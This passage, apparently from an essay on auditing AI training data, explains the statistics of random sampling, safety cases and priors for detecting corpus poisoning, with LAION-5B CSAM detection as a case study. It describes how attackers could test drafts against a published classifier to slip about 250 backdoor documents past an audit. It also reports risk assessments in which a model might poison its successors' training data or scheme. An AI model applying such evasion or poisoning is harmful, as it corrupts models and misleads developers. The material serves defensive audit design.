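These savings depend on the recall figure being accurate. If the classifier can't recognise the planted documents, a sample of the flagged pile will contain none of them, however many documents reviewers read. Reading the 1.2 million documents sampled from the whole corpus would still give a 26% chance of finding at least one of the 250 planted documents. It makes sense to sample the flagged pile first, because it takes so little time, and to use the remaining time to read random documents.

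### If the attacker can test drafts

An attacker with access to the classifier can avoid planting the extra 2,250 documents by writing 2,500 drafts, running the classifier on them, and planting only the 250 or so that it does not flag. The classifier's recall on the planted documents is then zero, although it may still be 90% on the auditor's test documents. The first row of the table applies again, and a clean result from the flagged pile is no evidence against an attack.

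The attacker can be an outsider. If the developer uses a published classifier, anyone can download it. Documents that get past one classifier may well get past another trained on similar data. An attacker with a language model can produce 2,500 drafts in minutes.

A developer can make it harder for an attacker to test drafts against the classifier by choosing or training the classifier after freezing the corpus. Election officials similarly generate the seed for an audit only after the results are final. An attacker might still guess what the classifier will look for, but can't predict a fair random draw. This is a good reason to have people read some randomly chosen documents even when the classifier chooses most of what they read.

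### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links to captioned images on the web. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, counts more than 5.85 billion entries. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

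If there were 3,226 abuse images in total, they made up about one in 1.8 million entries. Someone checking random entries would need to view 5.4 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 17.4 million to have the same chance of seeing one of the 1,008 confirmed images. A random sample of 10,000 would have missed all 3,226 about 99.4% of the time. Researchers couldn't have used random viewing anyway, because they may not legally go looking for such images.

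In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the method. The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Thiel recalled a default limit of about five queries a second. Checking every link at that rate would have taken 37 years, so the links had to be narrowed down even for automated checking.

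LAION had stored a score in the dataset for how likely each image was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA and passed the matches to a Canadian child-protection centre, whose staff could legally view them and remove false matches. The researchers then searched the dataset for images similar in theme to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. They also used a separate classifier to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with those of known abuse images.

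After reviewers confirm one planted document in a generated corpus, an auditor could use software to look for others like it, which may be far easier than finding the first.

Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number of abuse images could be two to five times what the team had found, or roughly 6,500 to 16,000. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than others. Most of the confirmed images had an unsafe score above 90%, but the search had started from images with high scores, so this is only weak evidence about those with low scores.

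A random sample could have replaced part of the guess. At five links a second, PhotoDNA can check a million links in about two and a half days. If a random million working links had produced no match, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of three known images per million links, or about 17,500 in a dataset of that size. That limit would not have covered dead links or images missing from PhotoDNA's database.

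LAION (2024) later compared the dataset with lists of fingerprints from child-protection organisations and released a cleaned version. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside organisations had confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION describes the new version as cleaned of "known links" to suspected material, which is fair because matching against a list cannot find images that are not on it.

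### A classifier audited only above its cut-off

Minder and colleagues used a classifier from an earlier project called SafeLM to score each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). Their generator added a reflection to every page that scored 3 or more. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic, rescore some of the flagged pages.

Claude reviewed 975 pages with a score of 5, confirmed only 2.7% as severe, and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets, source code, search engine spam, and domain ownership lookups. Claude gave a lower score to 98% of pages that had scored 4.

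Low precision was acceptable in this project because a false alarm meant only that a harmless page got a reflection it didn't need. The researchers therefore chose a low cut-off. Even at 2.7% precision, one in every 37 flagged pages is severe, which would be very good for people searching for something rare.

The audit also covered 1,000 pages with scores of 3 or 4, and Claude raised only three of them to severe. The researchers conclude that within the flagged set the classifier rarely underestimates harm. But pages with those scores were nearly four times as common as pages with a score of 5. If the sample was representative, severe pages that scored 5 made up about 0.027% of all pages, and severe pages that scored 3 or 4 made up another 0.011%. Nearly 30% of the severe pages in the flagged set would then have missed the top score. (With only three such pages in the sample, the true figure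 could be very different.)

The same thing could happen on a larger scale below the cut-off, where the researchers took no sample. More than 95% of all pages scored 0, 1 or 2. If 0.04% of those were severe, the classifier would have missed as many severe pages as it flagged, a recall of 50%.

If Claude had read a random sample of about 7,500 pages from the remainder and found no severe ones, that would have ruled out a miss rate that high. This is less than four times the number of pages Claude had already rescored, and having a model read them would have been inexpensive. The result would still have depended on Claude's judgement, which people could have checked by reading a small random sample of the same pages, as Walia and colleagues had someone do for their critic.

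## Arguing from a clean sample to a safe model

A clean sample is evidence about documents, but people deciding whether to release a model want to know how it will behave. To infer that the model is safe, a developer has to argue that the unread documents could not have given it a harmful behaviour. That argument can work for a generator's common mistakes, but it fails for a backdoor that needs only 250 documents in a billion, because a clean sample of 10,000 barely changes how confident the developer should be that no such backdoor exists.

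### The argument in steps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. A safety case built on a clean sample might run as follows:

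1. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the model trained on.
2. They would have recognised a bad document if they had read one.
3. They found none, so the share of bad documents is below a limit, such as 0.03%.
4. A share below that limit is harmless.
5. Therefore, the training data did not implant the behaviour in question.

Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. A developer who goes straight from "our reviewers found nothing" to "the data is safe" does the same thing, and usually leaves out the step about harmlessness.

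*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the logic of a safety case separately from confidence in each piece of evidence. In a sampling audit, careful sampling, good reviewers and more reading all increase confidence that the share is below 0.03%, but they don't support the inference that a share that small is harmless.

### Doubts about the list and the reviewers

Developers don't always know exactly what their models trained on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had one of its models, with access to internal records, check a draft risk report. The check found that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Leaked documents like these might not be on an auditor's sampling list.

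Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest handling such doubts by estimating the probability that an assumption holds and, to be cautious, counting every case in which it doesn't as a failure. If an auditor estimates a 5% chance that the sampling list left out part of the training data, confidence in the limit can't exceed 95%, even if reviewers read every document on the list.

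Reviewers may also fail to recognise a bad document. Auditors can raise the limit to allow for ordinary misses, but not reliably for disguised attacks, and not at all for subliminal learning.

### Whether a share below the limit is harmless

For some faults, this step is sound and fairly easy to check. Suppose a developer worries that botched word problems will make a model worse at arithmetic. The developer can train two small models, one on a corpus with 1% botched problems and one on a corpus with none, and compare them. If the difference is too small to matter, a limit of 0.03% leaves a wide margin. The larger model might respond differently, but ordinary tests would probably reveal a general decline in quality before release.

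In a corpus of a billion documents, the clean sample does not rule out a simple backdoor. The audit's upper limit of 0.03% allows 300,000 bad documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a backdoor. The same limit might be good enough in a much smaller corpus, so a safety case that calls a percentage harmless has to give the size of the corpus.

The obvious fix is for the developer to show that the corpus contains fewer than some number of bad documents, and that fewer than that number can't implant the behaviour. For 250 documents in a billion, this means reading 11.9 million. But 250 documents are known to be enough to implant the behaviour, and a safety case needs a number known to be harmless. Nobody tested the numbers between 100 and 250, so the developer should use 100. Reviewers would then have to read 29.5 million documents, which would take one person about 246 years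 of full-time work at a minute per document.

Even the figure of 100 comes from a small sample. The researchers trained 24 models with 100 poisoned documents each, and the attack failed in all of them. If those runs count as independent trials of the same attack, the rule of three puts the chance of success at up to about 12%. (The models differed in size and in the amount of training text, so this is only a rough guide.)

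A different attack may also need fewer than 100 documents, or use documents that look nothing like the ones reviewers expect. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to give chosen responses to particular prompts, although neither appeared in the training data. Reviewers looking for a trigger followed by strange behaviour would not find one.

The developer could instead narrow the conclusion to behaviours that take more than 0.03% of the corpus to instil. The argument is then valid if its other steps hold, but it no longer covers the backdoor that prompted the worry.

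### If poisoning was unlikely to begin with

A developer might accept all of this and reply that nobody was likely to have poisoned the corpus in the first place. Bayes' rule shows how to combine that belief, called the prior, with the result of the audit. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the audit = odds before × P(clean sample | 250 bad) / P(clean sample | none bad)

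If 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are planted, a random sample of 10,000 misses all of them with probability 0.9975. A corpus with no planted documents always gives a clean sample, so a clean sample multiplies the odds of poisoning by 0.9975.

The table shows how this changes several starting beliefs, assuming that the corpus contains either 250 bad documents or none and that reviewers recognise every bad document they read.

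| Probability of poisoning before the audit | After 10,000 clean documents | After 1 million | After 11.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.94% | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.98% | 8.0% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 0.9975% | 0.78% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.09975% | 0.078% | 0.005% |

A developer who starts with a prior of 0.1% may reasonably feel safe after reading 10,000 documents, but had almost as much reason to feel safe before reading them. The assurance comes from the prior, so the safety case needs to present the evidence for it: who could write to the corpus, whether anyone compared the stored files with hashes made at generation, and how easily an outsider could have added text to the source pages.

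A clean sample is stronger evidence against larger attacks. If the corpus is either clean or contains 500,000 planted documents, the same clean sample multiplies the odds that it is poisoned by 0.0067, a reduction of about 150-fold.

A good track record is weaker support than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an organisation has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion about its methods should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten corpora without poisoning, that is 11/12, so the eleventh has about an 8% chance of being poisoned. The developer would also have to know that the first ten were free of poisoning, and small audits couldn't have shown that.

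Very low priors deserve particular suspicion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses used to support claims that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong. If a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning, the chance that the calculation is mistaken is probably much larger.

### Choosing a prior when nothing has turned up

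Winkler and colleagues show that when no events have occurred, someone with no strong opinion has no single neutral prior to use. Statisticians have several "noninformative" priors, which are meant to make the result depend only on the data, but in this case they give very different answers. For the 167 patients who took the new contrast agent without a serious reaction, treating every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Other noninformative priors put more weight on risks near 0 and 100% and can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

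The choice of prior matters even more for a count of planted documents. After a clean sample of 10,000 from a billion, a prior that treats every share of bad documents as equally likely gives only a 0.25% probability that fewer than 250 are bad. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives about 5.6%, and priors that put still more weight near zero approach 100%. Nobody would accept the equal-likelihood prior on reflection, because it implies that half of all corpora are mostly bad and that only one in four million has fewer than 250 bad documents.

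Winkler and colleagues recommend an informed prior instead. In their example, a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no reactions, the doctor's upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit given by the rule of three. An auditor could likewise base a prior on evidence about access and sources, as long as the report states the prior so that a reader with a different one can redo the calculation.

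They also argue that a candid estimate is better than a cautious one, because an estimate that is cautious for one purpose may be risky for another. Smith, one of the three authors, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's cautious upper limit for the false positive rate made a false alarm look more likely and put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, whereas a prior based on expert advice put it above 5%.

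An auditor can make the same mistake. If reviewers have passed 13,000 documents without a false alarm and then flag one, an auditor who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the flag.

### Testing for failures too rare to see

Software engineers had a similar debate in the early 1990s about computers that controlled aircraft. A common target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such low rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

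They also warned against extrapolating from shorter tests. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the failures are independent. Poisoning experiments have the same limitation. A few dozen training runs can show that 250 documents are dangerous, but not that a smaller number is safe in every larger model.

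Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. The same formula, applied to a corpus of a billion documents after a clean sample of 10,000, gives an even chance that the next 10,000 are clean and a 1 in 100,000 chance that all the unread ones are. Anyone who expects a program to survive a million hours after testing it for a thousand essentially has to have believed it would before the test.

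They then asked whether combining several kinds of evidence would solve the problem. They found that a good development record together with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the message but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, which depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very long tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and whatever judged the results. In a corpus audit, the equivalents are the sampling list and the reviewers. Littlewood and Strigini also wanted more attention to the probability that a program has no faults.

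Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turned that idea into a formula. If a program is free of faults with probability p, and a faulty one fails on each flight with probability q, the chance of n flights without failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

However large n becomes, the result never falls below p. Good engineering provides the evidence for p, and test flights show that q is unlikely to be large. A thousand test flights can't justify confidence in hundreds of millions of flights, but they may be enough for a small fleet's first six months. The record from those months then supports confidence in the next six.

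The first half of this argument carries over well to training data. Strict control of who can write to a corpus is evidence that nobody planted anything in it, and that evidence doesn't weaken as the corpus grows. The second half is less useful against backdoors. A developer could release a model to a few users and extend access as its track record improves, but ordinary users don't type the trigger, so even a million of their conversations would give little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

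A more recent method, from Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), doesn't need a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports and calculates the worst result consistent with them. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a corpus of a billion documents contains nothing planted, and doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is spread over possible numbers of planted documents. For the claim that fewer than 250 documents are planted, the worst case assigns the entire 10% to an attack with exactly 250. A clean sample of 10,000 documents then raises the auditor's confidence in the claim from 90% to 90.02%, and one of 11.9 million would raise it to 99.4%.

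*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when other evidence is weak and test results may depend on one another, a conservative assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. A clean audit can also reduce confidence, for a simpler reason. If a generator is known to make a certain mistake in one document out of a hundred, and reviewers report none in 10,000 documents, the reviewers are most likely missing it.

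### What defenders can do after the attack

Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have reason for some optimism because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model, and adapt the search along the way.

Keeping the frozen corpus is an advantage because the developer can later search it for planted documents with classifiers that don't exist yet. If a user reports that a strange phrase makes the model write gibberish, the developer can search the whole corpus, rather than a sample, for documents that contain the phrase. The discovery may still come too late, especially if the developer has published the weights and can't recall them.

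A plain random sample makes little use of the defender's second move, because it doesn't respond to anything the defender learns. It may still deter attackers, depending on how many documents they need to plant. If reviewers read 10,000 documents out of a billion, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of discovery can plant about 1,000 documents, and one who accepts 10% can plant about 10,500. Those odds won't stop an attacker who needs 250 documents, but they would worry one who needs hundreds of thousands, as Hu and colleagues did for their most reliable backdoors in agents. Employees may be easier to deter than outsiders, since they have a job to lose and may not know how much the reviewers read.

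Sampling is a much stronger deterrent for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, where a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one of 50 planted examples 99.5% of the time. Reading a sample can also reveal systematic faults in a corpus of any size, and finding them is reason enough for many audits.

### What developers and regulators rely on

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published safety arguments since 2025, and neither rests its main conclusions on a random sample of training documents. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to the subject, considering among other dangers that the model might poison the training data of future models. The report rates "data review, monitoring, and related safeguards" as only a weak mitigating factor and gives more weight to evidence that the model is unlikely to try. It also describes backdoors from deliberate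 poisoning as especially difficult to catch in tests of the finished model.

The low rating makes sense for a few hundred planted documents. It may be too low for a model that slants everything it writes for its successors, if reviewers can see the slant.

These reports already use priors openly. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic starts from a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training process would not produce a model with coherent harmful goals, then adds evidence from training and testing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "prior expectations" as the first claim in its section on the current models' behaviour. This claim is based on experience with earlier models and on what the training rewards.

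*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first such report, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. METR also recommended ways to reduce the risk further, including some on filtering training data.

Google DeepMind instead argued that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines that argument. An argument from inability doesn't require clean data, because a model that can't carry out a complicated plan can't carry it out in response to a trigger either. The argument doesn't rule out simple triggered behaviours such as writing gibberish.

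Proposals for writing safety cases give training data a small role. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven families, including empirical, expert-driven and operational evidence, but none is specifically for reviews of training data. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) would accept training logs as additional support for other arguments, but calls for much more research before anyone relies on them to show that a model is trustworthy.

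Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to give more weight to how a model was developed. They complain that these cases mostly rest on the failure to find problems at release, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not only because test planes didn't crash. Records of how a developer generated, protected and sampled a corpus would fit the kind of safety case they want.

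The European Union's AI Act requires measures to guard high-risk systems against data poisoning where appropriate, but it sets no sample size and no limit on the share or number of bad documents.

### Two claims an auditor might write

Suppose the auditor of a billion-document corpus has drawn 10,000 documents correctly and found no bad ones. The reviewers recognised 140 of 200 test documents, so their sensitivity could be as low as 0.63. The evidence supports a claim like this:

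> We froze the list of one billion documents on which the developer then trained the model, and drew 10,000 of them at random with equal probability. Our reviewers found none of the kinds of bad document defined in the audit plan. We conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.06% of the documents are bad in ways that our reviewers recognise as readily as they recognised our test documents. The corpus could still contain up to 600,000 such documents. We draw no conclusion about whether the model has a backdoor.

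The limit is 0.06% instead of 0.03% because it allows for the documents that reviewers miss and for uncertainty about how many they miss. The same evidence does not support this claim:

> We reviewed a random sample of 10,000 training documents and found nothing malicious. We are therefore 95% confident that nobody has poisoned the training data and that the model has no backdoor.

The 95% confidence level in this version applies to an upper limit on the share of bad documents, but the auditor has attached it to the claim that there are none. If somebody had planted 250 bad documents in the corpus, the auditor could still have written the same paragraph at least 99.7% of the time.
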